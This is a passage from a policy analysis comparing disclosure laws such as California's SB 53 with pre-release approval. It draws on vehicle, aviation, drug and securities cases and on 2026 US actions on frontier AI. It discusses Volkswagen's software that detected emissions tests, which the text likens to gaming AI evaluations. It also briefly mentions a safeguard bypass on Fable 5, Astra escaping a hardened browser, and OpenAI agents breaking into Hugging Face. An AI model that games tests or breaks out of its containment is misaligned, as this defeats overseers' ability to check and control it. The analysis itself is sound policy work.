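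NHTSA amended the order later in 2021 and again in 2023 and 2025. The 2023 version gave companies five days to report some less serious crashes (Walters and Watkins, *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Reporting ADS- and ADAS-Involved Crashes*, 2023). The 2025 version extended the deadline for the most serious crashes from one day to five, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). When several companies are involved in a crash, they also no longer all have to report it (FleetOwner, *NHTSA loosens autonomous vehicle regulations*, 2025).

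A longer deadline isn't necessarily worse, since a company may not know much on the first day, but it also gives the company more time to decide what to leave out.

The order was due to expire in April 2026, and NHTSA planned to replace it with a permanent rule, according to Mondaq's *NHTSA to Propose Rule Codifying Crash Reporting Requirements for Automated Driving*. The agency invited comments on the reporting requirements until 25 June 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *NHTSA Wants More Data on Robotaxi Crashes*.

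NHTSA publishes the reports, but they are hard to interpret. NHTSA warns on its data page that the totals in some charts exceed the number of crashes, because several companies may have reported the same one. The order also doesn't require companies to say how far their vehicles drove, so if one company reports 20 crashes and another reports 10, nobody can tell from the reports which has the safer cars.

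Companies can fill the gap with statistics they choose themselves. In June 2026 two senators asked NHTSA to examine the crash figures that Tesla publishes for its "Full Self-Driving" system, according to Claims Journal's *Senators Ask for Review of Tesla's 'Full Self-Driving' Safety Data* (2026). Any company that picks its own comparison can draw a wrong conclusion from correct numbers, for example by comparing new cars on easy roads with a national average that includes old cars on bad roads.

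### Cruise leaves out the dragging

On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a GM subsidiary. The taxi ran over her and stopped. Its software didn't detect that she was underneath, so the taxi tried to pull over and dragged her more than 20 feet, as ArcaMax recounts.

Cruise reported the crash to NHTSA, as the order required, but did not mention the dragging. Its employees later gave NHTSA a video that showed the dragging. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said it had learned of the dragging from another government agency. Cruise disputed this, saying it had shown the department the whole video.

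Cruise eventually admitted that it gave NHTSA a false record to influence a federal investigation, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California (*Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*). The record described a real crash but left out the worst part. An AI developer's incident report could easily be false in the same way.

| Authority | What Cruise paid |
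|---|---|
| NHTSA | $1.5 million |
| Federal prosecutors | $500,000 |
| California Public Utilities Commission | $112,500 |

The fines total about $2.1 million. Chapman (2024) reported the NHTSA penalty for the Associated Press, and Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash* reports the smallest fine. Prosecutors agreed to defer the criminal case if Cruise cooperated and sent them annual reports. Courthouse News' *Driverless car company admits to lying about pedestrian crash, but escapes prosecution* reports that prosecutors cited Cruise's prompt internal investigation and offer to cooperate.

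Losing its California permits hurt Cruise far more than the fines did. The Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the permits 22 days after the crash, saying that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise then stopped driverless operations across the country. Its chief executive resigned in November, and in December it cut about a quarter of its staff. A year later GM stopped funding the robotaxi business. It had spent more than $10 billion on the business, and the fines were about 0.02 per cent of that.

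The loss of the permits wasn't the only reason for the closure. GM also pointed to the cost of expanding and to growing competition, and Cruise might have lost its permits even if it had described the crash fully. But the fines were so small compared with the closure that these doubts hardly matter. Losing permission to operate is the sanction that a company in this position has reason to fear, and California could impose it only because it required permission. SB 53 gives the state no such power over AI models, so a developer that left the worst part out of an incident report would face something more like the fines.

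### The safety cases in Congress

Two federal bills in 2026 would have companies write a "safety case" for automated vehicles, meaning a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a vehicle is safe enough. Neither bill would require companies to publish it.

The *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026*, as introduced in Congress in February, would forbid the sale of an automated vehicle unless the manufacturer had prepared a safety case. The safety case would have to support the conclusion that the system poses no unreasonable risk, and would describe the "acceptance criteria" the manufacturer used. NHTSA could ask to see it but would not have to approve it. Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety, an advocacy group, objected that manufacturers wouldn't even have to submit it routinely, Smart Cities Dive reported.

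The same bill would replace the crash-reporting order for fully automated systems. Companies would get at least 30 days to report a crash instead of five, a much weaker requirement. They would also have to report the miles their vehicles drove, so people could at last compare crash rates. NHTSA would share the data with the public, apart from confidential business information.

Under the bill, states could no longer ban the sale of an automated vehicle that had a safety case. They would keep their powers over traffic laws and vehicle registration, so it isn't clear whether California could still do what it did to Cruise. A House panel advanced the bill by 12 votes to 11 (Briceno, 2026, *Congress moves to set national rules for self-driving cars, overriding states*).

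The other bill covers trucks and buses and has much broader support. The House transportation committee approved it by 62 votes to 2 in May as part of a $580 billion transport package. The Department of Transportation would have to write a standard within two years under which manufacturers use a safety case to show that an automated truck is at least as safe as one with a human driver (Peters, Fischer and Little, 2026, *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles*). The package had not become law by mid-November, when campaigners were urging Democrats to drop it (Wilson, 2026, *Petitions Push Democrats to Ditch Dangerous New Transportation Bill*).

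The truck bill at least sets a level of safety that a manufacturer must reach. "As safe as a human driver" is hard to measure, but a manufacturer can't lower that standard by editing its own document.

### Who writes the standard

Car makers certify that they have met standards set by the government, whereas AI developers report on how well they have met standards they wrote themselves. This difference is the main reason not to treat the record of vehicle self-certification as a forecast for SB 53.

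In a basic federal brake test, a passenger car travelling at 100 kilometres an hour must stop within 70 metres. Suppose Congress replaced this rule with a requirement that each manufacturer publish its own stopping distance and meet it. A company that promised 60 metres and needed 65 would break the law, even though its cars were safer than the old rule required, while a company that promised 120 metres and needed 110 would comply. NHTSA could still buy cars from dealers and test them, and its tests would accurately show which companies had kept their promises, but the 110-metre car would stay on the road.

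An official standard for AI would be harder to write than one for brakes. NHTSA could insist on objective terms because engineers already knew how to measure a stopping distance, whereas experts still disagree about how to measure whether a model gives real help with a biological weapon. Spot tests would also be harder. Officials could buy access to a released model like any other customer, but they couldn't buy access to one that a developer is still using only in-house.

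## How disclosure compares with approval before release

A government that doubts a company's word can require the company to get permission before it sells a product. Disclosure may have serious weaknesses and still be the better choice if approval has worse ones. Comparing the two fairly is hard, because countries that check products differently usually also have different safety standards, courts and customers. Much of the evidence from older fields compares strict approval with lenient approval, so it is more useful for deciding how to run an approval system than whether to have one.

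### Volkswagen passed the test

European countries approve a car's design before it goes on sale, while American car makers certify their own. In 2023, about 12 of every 100,000 Americans died on the roads, compared with 4 to 5 in the European Union. Americans also drive much further and in larger vehicles, so the difference doesn't show that approval saves lives.

*Comparing Motor-Vehicle Crash Risk of EU and US Vehicles* (Flannagan and colleagues, 2015) used crash records to compare vehicles built to European and American standards. The European-standard vehicles protected people better in front and side crashes, and the American-standard vehicles did better in rollovers. These differences probably come from what each standard requires rather than who checks compliance, so the study can't show whether approval catches more violations.

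The United States also uses prior approval for exhaust emissions. A manufacturer needs an EPA certificate for each group of car models before it can sell them. The EPA bases its decision mostly on laboratory tests, which the manufacturer runs with the car on rollers, following a published procedure. European authorities worked in much the same way.

From 2008, Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected this test from clues such as the position of the steering wheel. The software ran the emissions controls fully during the test but weakened them on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen sold about 11 million of these cars worldwide, and neither American nor European approval prevented these sales.

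The evidence came from people with no role in the approval. A research group, the International Council on Clean Transportation, paid West Virginia University to drive three diesel cars in California with measuring equipment on board. The university reported in 2014 that a Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and a Passat 5 to 20 times, while a BMW mostly kept within it. Volkswagen blamed technical faults for over a year. It confessed in September 2015, after the EPA and California's regulator made clear they would not certify its 2016 diesels without an explanation.

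So approval failed to detect the cheating, but the threat to refuse the next approval got the truth out of the company.

Europe's system was also weak because a manufacturer could choose which member state's authority to apply to, and one approval was valid across the Union. In 2014 the same research group road-tested 15 new diesel cars and found that the cars' nitrogen oxide emissions averaged about seven times the European limit. Since September 2020, European authorities have had to test cars already on sale, and the European Commission can fine manufacturers up to €30,000 per car. Europe kept its approval system but added the kind of later check that American vehicle safety law relies on.

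### Boeing approves its own work

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve the design of an airliner before anyone can fly passengers in it, but it doesn't have enough engineers to examine everything. The law therefore lets it appoint the manufacturer's employees to do much of its approval work. Boeing had about 1,500 people in this role, and the FAA office that supervised them had a staff of a few dozen. By November 2016, the FAA had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans for the 737 MAX to Boeing, according to a 2020 timeline by the Department of Transportation's inspector general.

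The software behind both crashes could push the plane's nose down because of a false reading from a single sensor. During development, Boeing increased how far the software could move the tail surface at a time from 0.6 degrees to 2.5. The House transportation committee found in its 2020 investigation that key FAA staff did not know how powerful the software had become. It also found that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to a false activation in a simulator in 2012, and had called the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond in four seconds, and the company did not tell the FAA about the test result.

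The FAA's conduct after the first crash is harder to excuse, and it shows that a regulator with the power to stop a product may still choose not to use it. The FAA calculated that without a fix, the fleet might have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. It told airlines how pilots should respond to a false activation, and let the plane keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. The second crash came about three months after that calculation.

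This case doesn't show that approval has failed in aviation. From March 2009 to the end of 2024, accidents on scheduled American passenger airlines killed a handful of people. But nobody can say how much design approval contributed to that record, because airlines also have highly trained pilots, air traffic control and thorough crash investigations.

An AI approval authority would face a worse version of the FAA's staffing problem, because developers employ most of the people who understand frontier models. If the authority delegated the work to developers, they would judge their own models, as they do now, but the models would be officially certified.

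### Medical devices approved first in Europe

Medical devices allow a closer comparison because companies often sell the same product in Europe and the United States. Around 2010, a company that wanted to sell a high-risk device in Europe had to show a private certification firm, which it chose and paid, that the device was safe and worked as intended. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also wanted evidence that such a device helped patients, so companies often went to Europe first.

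In a 2016 study in the medical journal *BMJ*, Thomas Hwang and colleagues followed 309 heart, orthopaedic and neurological devices approved in Europe between 2005 and 2010. They counted how many later had a safety alert or recall.

| Where the device first received approval | Devices | With a safety alert or recall |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | 232 | 62 (27%) |
| United States | 77 | 11 (14%) |

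After adjusting for other differences, Hwang and colleagues estimated that the devices that went to Europe first had 2.9 times the rate of alerts and recalls, with a margin of error from 1.4 to 6.2.

The stricter system probably did keep out some dangerous devices, but the two groups of devices aren't fully comparable. Companies chose where to apply first, and those with riskier devices may have preferred the easier system. The European group also includes 103 devices that never received American approval. The study counted the harm from approving devices too early, but not the harm to patients who had to wait for a good device. Because both systems required approval, the study can't show what would have happened if companies only had to publish their test results.

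### The price of proving that drugs work

Before 1962, a new drug could go on sale in the United States 60 days after the company applied, unless the FDA objected that it might not be safe. This rule was enough to keep thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in about 10,000 babies around the world, from going on sale there, because an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, kept asking for better evidence. In 1962, Congress required companies to wait for FDA approval and to prove that their drugs worked.

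Sam Peltzman tried to measure the cost of the new law in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973). He used data from before 1962 to estimate how the size of the drug market affected the number of new drugs, and predicted about 41 a year for the rest of the decade. The actual number was about 16, and he attributed the difference to the law. He estimated that the law's net cost to patients was equal to a tax of 5 to 10 per cent on all their medicines.

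His estimate of the benefits relied on doctors' judgment. He reasoned that if many of the older drugs had been useless, doctors would have learned this and stopped prescribing them, but he found little sign that they had. Critics doubted that doctors could tell which drugs worked. The National Academy of Sciences reviewed the drugs that had gone on sale between 1938 and 1962, and by 1984 the FDA had used its findings to decide on almost all of about 3,400 products. The FDA judged 1,051 of them, nearly a third, ineffective. Doctors had been prescribing many of these for years. This is worrying for disclosure because most buyers of an AI model are less equipped to judge what they read about it than doctors are to judge what they read about a drug.

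The fall in new drugs also had other causes, since it started before 1962 and happened in other countries too. In 1978, Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Thomas compared the United States with Britain and found that new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States during the 1960s and about threefold in Britain. If the United States would otherwise have followed the British trend, the law halved the number of new drugs per dollar. That is a large loss, but much smaller than the full sixfold fall. Britain began to review new drugs more closely in the same decade, so the comparison may understate the effect of stricter review.

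### States that judged the shares themselves

American securities law once used disclosure and approval at the same time. Kansas passed the first merit review law in 1911, and many other states adopted the system, which let an official refuse a share offering that seemed unfair to buyers or too risky. Congress chose disclosure for the federal law in 1933, but the states kept their power to refuse offerings.

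The Kansas official claimed to have approved fewer than 100 of the 1,400 to 1,500 companies that applied in the first year and a half. He may have stopped a lot of fraud, but he was also the state's bank commissioner, and Jonathan Macey and Geoffrey Miller argue in *Origin of the Blue Sky Laws* (1991) that small banks supported laws like this because shares competed with them for people's savings.

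In December 1980, Massachusetts stopped ordinary investors from buying Apple's first public shares because it considered them overpriced at $22. Someone who bought one share elsewhere and kept it had 224 shares after later splits, worth over $50,000 by late 2025. One mistake proves little, since the bad companies that states turned away are mostly forgotten. A few small studies disagree on whether the offerings that states refused did worse than those they accepted. In 1996 Congress ended this kind of state review, called merit review, for shares that trade on the main national exchanges, so no state official had to decide whether Anthropic's shares were worth buying.

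### Federal approval of AI without published rules

No American statute requires a developer to get approval for an AI model, but in June 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both found that they needed the federal government's consent.

On 2 June, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a CRS briefing for Congress, presents it as setting up an effort to work with companies on AI security. According to Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, the National Security Agency uses classified tests to assess how good a model is at hacking, then decides whether it counts as a "covered frontier model". If it does, the developer gives the government access for 30 days before giving "trusted partners" early access. The order doesn't define a trusted partner or say how long the early access lasts or when everybody else can have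 the model. Taking part is voluntary, and the order states that it creates no licensing requirement.

Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for foreign nationals, including those on its own staff (Sobhan, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, 2026). Anthropic switched off both models for all its customers (Greenberg Traurig, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*). The company later said the government had acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards (MLex, *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5*, 2026). Fable 5 returned on 1 July after 19 days offline (Bove, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026).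 The government cleared Mythos 5 for American organizations.

On 26 June, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. The company said that the government had requested this and that such a process should not become the long-term default, according to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). On 8 July, news broke that the administration had agreed to a broad launch. In early August, the administration reportedly completed the framework the order had called for but declined to publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

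Critics with very different politics made similar complaints. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, wrote in *What Should Be Done* (2026) that nobody, apparently including the administration, knew what a developer had to do to get a licence. Five Democratic senators asked for an explanation of the "opaque" standards (Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's office, 2026). The free-market James Madison Institute warned that any government able to block a developer's revenue can demand concessions, which may start with safety and extend to what a model is allowed to output. The left-leaning Center for American Progress imagined officials making one political party a trusted partner before an election and excluding the other.

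Without published criteria to compare the decision with, it's hard for an outsider to tell whether the bypass of Fable 5's safeguards was a serious danger or a convenient reason to hurt Anthropic. The administration had been in a legal fight with the company over a defence contract since February. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the result the worst version of licensing, because officials acted arbitrarily and only after the release. It also noted that Anthropic thinks the government should be able to block unsafe models.

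Who applies the standard also matters. The Federation of American Scientists, in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), objects that the head of the NSA both sets the threshold and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. It suggests that federally funded research centers, which don't take developers' money, assess the tests. In November, the Associated Press reported that officials at the Commerce Department's AI testing center had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office (PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety*, 2026).

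There is a good argument for keeping part of the process secret. Volkswagen could cheat because it knew exactly how its cars would be tested, and a developer that knew the NSA's questions could train its model to fail them. But a government can publish how much danger it will accept, and how a company can appeal, without publishing the questions. American vehicle regulators similarly publish the standard but don't announce which cars they will buy to test.

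The episode shows that officials can take a model off the market within days, which none of the state AI laws allows them to do. This worked because the models ran on Anthropic's own servers. Outsiders can't tell from the episode whether approval makes models safer without knowing what danger officials saw on 12 June and why they found it acceptable by 1 July.

### What approval could add, and what it would rest on

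Daniel Carpenter, a historian of the FDA, and Carson Ezell examined a similar agency for AI in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). They define approval regulation as compulsory experiments combined with a licence that depends on the results. The compulsory experiments are the most attractive part, because a duty to disclose can discourage companies from testing.

The ten firms from the disclosure theory show how large the difference could be. Under a duty to disclose, a firm that didn't test still earned $640,000, so the test was worth only $20,000 to it. Suppose instead that no firm may sell without a test, and the authority refuses any product with an expected harm above $200. A firm that doesn't test then earns nothing, while one that does has a three in five chance of approval and earns $490,000 on average, so it will run any test that costs less than $490,000. The two most dangerous of the tested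 products never reach customers. Firms would also run some tests that cost more than they are worth, which is one reason drug development is so expensive.

Carpenter and Ezell doubt that approval before release would suit frontier AI without being adapted. A pill stays the same after approval, whereas a developer or customer can retrain a model or connect it to new tools. A drug trial with a few thousand patients can reveal how often a side effect occurs, but no trial can reveal how often a model will contribute to a catastrophe, and nobody can reliably estimate that risk. Harm from a model can also spread far beyond its users. They conclude that regulators should first learn from other kinds of AI regulation and from better tests. Disclosure could then be a step towards approval, if the disclosed documents are good enough for regulators to learn from.

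Supporters of binding rules think this learning has gone on long enough. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups told senators in a September letter that transparency would keep falling short without mandatory government standards. They cited that summer's incidents with AI agents and accounts from whistleblowers. They argued for standards and compulsory independent tests, which a government could also enforce after release, as it does with cars.

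Delay also has a cost. In the earlier example, a new model would raise its developer's revenue by a tenth, so a 30-day delay would cost a developer with $20 billion in yearly revenue about $164 million. If a review of that length could prevent a $50 billion disaster, the delay would be worth it if the review prevented one for at least one in about 300 models. Lost revenue is a crude measure of the cost to society, since customers also lose the use of the model and some of the revenue moves to rivals. People who think the true figure is one in 30 will want approval, unlike those who think it is one in 30,000, and current tests can't settle which of them is right.

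Approval may also protect large companies from competition. Just Security argues that the leading developers could gain from the June order because they would help write the rules and choose the trusted partners, while smaller rivals were left out. Kansas's banks may also have seen merit review as protection from competition.

### The bills in Congress

The idea of licensing AI is older than the June order. A 2023 Senate proposal published by Senator Blumenthal's office would have required developers of models like GPT-4 to register with an independent body. That body could have audited developers and would have licensed only those that tested their models before deployment.

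A bipartisan House draft published on 4 June 2026, two days after Trump signed the order, was closer to SB 53. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that it would have required large developers to publish frameworks, with penalties of up to $1 million a day, and would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years. Because the maximum was set per day, a false statement that stayed online for three months could have cost about $90 million, with no argument over how to count violations. In July the sponsors cut the draft down to the FRONTIER Act, which *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* describes as still mainly about visibility, but with an emergency power added.

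In September, senators went further and discussed requiring developers to design their products to prevent catastrophes and letting the government block unsafe models. Developers would be able to challenge a block in federal court, and states would no longer be able to enforce their own laws on some of the same risks (Rozen, *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, 2026). The Center for American Progress had called for the right to go to court, among other protections, in response to the events of June. But the senators never published a text, and by 29 September the talks had stalled (Everett and Gold, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026).

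That same day, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord instead. The companies promised internal controls, an independent outside auditor and a board committee to read the auditors' reports (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding". The companies have agreed to hire the auditors by 31 December (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, 2026).

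*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three serious bills that existed by early December. Each bill would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department to have models tested, and would allow the government to block dangerous ones.

| Bill | Stage on 4 December 2026 | Who would test the models | How the government could stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Introduced in the Senate on 3 December | Independent verification organizations | By refusing approval, which every advanced model would need |
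| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft in the House | Government evaluators placed inside the companies | The commerce secretary could block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | New version from Representative Lori Trahan | Independent verification organizations | The government could block dangerous models, but would set no binding safety standards |

Only the MONITOR Act is a full licensing system. The three sponsors of the SAFE AI Act published an outline of it on 19 November (Congresswoman Sara Jacobs's office, 2026). It is closer to what NHTSA does for cars because the government would write the standards, but the government would also test models before release and even before in-house use. The Act would put government evaluators inside companies, the reverse of the arrangement at Boeing, where company employees did the government's work. It is the only one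 of the three bills with sponsors from both parties. None of the bills would override stronger state laws, so developers would still have to publish what SB 53 requires.

None of the three is close to becoming law. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill that hasn't passed by then will have to be reintroduced. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after it passed, so even if the new Congress passed it in its first week, most of its rules would not apply until July 2028. The commerce secretary could, however, issue emergency orders almost immediately after it passed.

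## Surveys of what AI developers disclose in frameworks and system cards

Whatever Congress decides, outsiders will depend on safety frameworks and system cards for much of what they know about the most advanced models. Several research groups score these documents, and their surveys are a first check on whether SB 53 has led developers to disclose more or promise more. None of the surveys measures conduct, so a developer can score well by promising a test it never runs, or poorly because it never mentions a good test it ran. As of early December 2026, nobody seems to have scored the same kind of document by exactly the same method before and after SB 53 took effect, though two editions of one index come close.

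### How much companies publish

The Foundation Model Transparency Index has tracked AI companies' transparency since 2023. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 items. Of these items, 34 concern what goes into a model, such as training data and computing power, 30 concern the model and its release, and 36 concern its later use. Seven companies submitted reports about themselves, and the researchers gathered the information on the other six, including Anthropic and xAI.

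| Edition | Companies | Average score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 |
| 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 |
| 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 |

The lower average in 2025 doesn't prove that companies became more secretive. In 2024 the researchers began asking companies for reports, and the companies responded by publishing new information on about 17 items each. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) then revised the items and set stricter standards for several of them, so a company could lose points without withdrawing any information.

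But the companies all faced the same new items, and their scores fell by very different amounts. Amazon lost 2 points, Anthropic 5, Google 6, OpenAI 14, Meta 29 and Mistral 37. Harder items alone probably don't explain such a wide range. Some companies withdrew information. For example, AI21 Labs published the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024, but not in 2025.

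Most of the index has little to do with catastrophic risk. Five items cover risks and five cover the safeguards built into the model, while 12 cover how the company got its training data. IBM's score of 95 therefore doesn't show that its models are safer than Anthropic's. Wan and colleagues found that companies usually publish the results of risk tests but not enough detail for anyone to repeat the tests.

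The large developers Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that such companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low rank but gain little from a high one. If so, publicity can raise the worst performers to the average but not much further.

A later survey covers developers' practices after release, such as sharing data on how people use the models and reporting incidents. Its researchers read more than 150 documents from 13 developers, according to AIhub's *Report on foundation model impacts released* (2026). Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) calls the progress uneven and warns that voluntary commitments and new laws increasingly keep disclosures from the public. SB 53's confidential summaries of risks from internal use are an example.

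### How firm the safety frameworks are

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the frameworks of 12 companies from 0 to 100 per cent on each of 65 criteria taken from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Companies scored lower for saying they "may consider" a measure than for promising it.

Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 per cent, with a median of 18 per cent. The scores are low partly because Stelling and colleagues judged the frameworks by the standards of industries with decades of practice. But a company that had copied the best existing framework for each criterion would have scored 54 per cent, three times the median. Most companies could therefore have promised much more without waiting for better science.

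All 12 companies scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk they would accept. They often used words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without defining them in measurable terms. Under SB 53, the attorney general would struggle to show that a company exceeded a limit it never stated.

A company scores higher in the study for having a threshold, even one set too high to catch a dangerous model. The researchers worked at SaferAI, which had also helped write the framework of G42, the company that came third. The study examined frameworks from before SB 53 took effect, so repeating it on the 2026 frameworks would be the most direct test of whether the Act changed companies' frameworks.

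The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades companies rather than documents. Seven experts read model cards, research papers, companies' survey answers and other evidence on 37 indicators, and each expert decides how much weight to give the evidence. The two latest editions appeared in December 2025, before the Act took effect, and in July 2026, after it did.

| Developer | Framework score from Stelling and colleagues, 2025 | Grade for safety frameworks from Future of Life Institute, July 2026 | Overall grade, December 2025 | Overall grade, July 2026 |
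|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | B- | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C | C | C |
| Meta | 21% | C- | D | D+ |
| xAI | 16% | D | D | F |

Of the three Chinese developers in both editions of the index, two got worse grades in July and one kept the same grade. Across all eight companies, one grade improved, three stayed the same and four got worse. The grades are judgments by a small panel, so small changes mean little, but they don't show a general improvement in safety after January.

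The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published or expanded frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. Some of these frameworks still lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who makes the decisions.

There is very little evidence on whether companies follow their frameworks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls the effectiveness of frameworks uncertain and notes that outsiders have done few assessments of compliance. An earlier update, the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), describes a study that found companies had kept older voluntary commitments inconsistently. They did best on marking AI-generated content, for example with watermarks, and worst on securing model weights. Perhaps companies keep the promises that outsiders can check, but some may also have had good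 security that they didn't describe publicly.

### One threshold, from the definition to the system card

A model has now reached OpenAI's threshold for "Critical" cybersecurity capability, so the threshold shows what a framework can commit a developer to. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches it if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and write working attacks on them. A model also reaches it if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target, given only a general goal.

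In the table that defines its Critical threshold, OpenAI says it will "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. The table doesn't set a particular test or pass mark. OpenAI also promises not to release a model that reaches the threshold until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends what is sufficient, but the company's leaders can reject its advice. A board committee oversees their decisions.

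The wording lets OpenAI decide how many systems are "many", and the halt lasts only until it has *specified* the safeguards, which is easier than building them. A critic wrote in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that it was very unclear how much assurance would be enough for safeguards at the lower, "High" level. The framework's wording was also central to the dispute over OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex model in early 2026.

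The critic thought the Critical threshold sounded extremely high. Less than 17 months after publishing the definition, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that a coming model called Astra had reached that threshold (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 7 August 2026).

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the company's tests of Astra. Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because some of the answers might have been in the training data, OpenAI built a new version from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra did much better than its predecessor on this version too, and used two previously unknown flaws. In tests led by experts, it broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra was at the Critical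 level.

On 7 August, OpenAI paused only the work on Astra that did not yet meet its stricter security controls. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) also reports a two-week pause in one kind of training for the company's latest models, and OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Whether this satisfied the promise to halt depends on when OpenAI had specified its Critical safeguards, and its announcements don't give a date.

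OpenAI delayed valuable work and estimated that monitoring used about 20 per cent as much computing power as the activity it monitored. This is some of the best evidence that a framework can affect conduct, but it is not conclusive. OpenAI's agents had just broken into Hugging Face, which gave the company good reason to slow down even without a framework.

As it had promised, OpenAI (2026) reported the result in the system card for the released model, GPT-6 Astra, where it states that this is its first model to reach the Critical level. An outsider can therefore trace this threshold from its definition to the result, but has to rely on OpenAI's judgment that the safeguards were sufficient.

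### The promise outside the legal document

SB 53 may not oblige OpenAI to keep its promise to halt development. On 28 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how its practices fit the new laws. OpenAI presents this document as the framework that SB 53 requires, and it defines the highest level of cyber capability in almost the same words as the older framework.

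| | *Preparedness Framework* | *Frontier Governance Framework* |
|---|---|---|
| Role | OpenAI's own policy, which can go beyond the law | OpenAI's framework under SB 53 |
| Name of the level | Critical | Tier 3 |
| During development | Halt until OpenAI has specified Critical safeguards | Development may continue if OpenAI considers the remaining risk acceptable |
| Before release | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" severe harm | "Appropriate" safeguards that bring the risk down to an acceptable level |

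The attorney general could argue that the duty to comply still covers the promise to halt, because OpenAI writes in the newer document that the two "together describe" its practices. A false statement about a halt could also violate the Act's separate ban on misleading the public. But the duty most clearly covers the document with the weaker promise.

Anthropic made a similar split. It uses a separate framework to comply with SB 53 and still calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. Each company can therefore be ambitious in its voluntary document and more careful in the one the state can enforce. The companies may also have an innocent reason to put the enforceable duties in one place, since European rules require some of the same information.

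### Developers withdraw promises to pause

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause regardless of what other companies did. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy separates what the company will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and includes an appendix on its commitments related to competitors. According to *Anthropic Releases Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0 with New Safety Roadmap*, the company said its capability thresholds were "far more ambiguous" than it had expected. Anthropic also added regular risk reports, rules for outside review, and a public list of safety goals on which it will grade itself.

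OpenAI loosened its commitments in April 2025. It had previously said it would not release a model with more than "medium" risk. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would now consider releasing a "high risk" model after taking steps to reduce the danger, and even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released something similar. The first change was smaller than it sounds, because the old limit applied to the risk that remained after safeguards.

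According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), reviewers for the Future of Life Institute found that Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or eliminated commitments to pause. xAI included specific thresholds in a draft framework but removed them from the final version in August 2025. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI's Grok 4 model, released that July, exceeded the draft's cyber thresholds.

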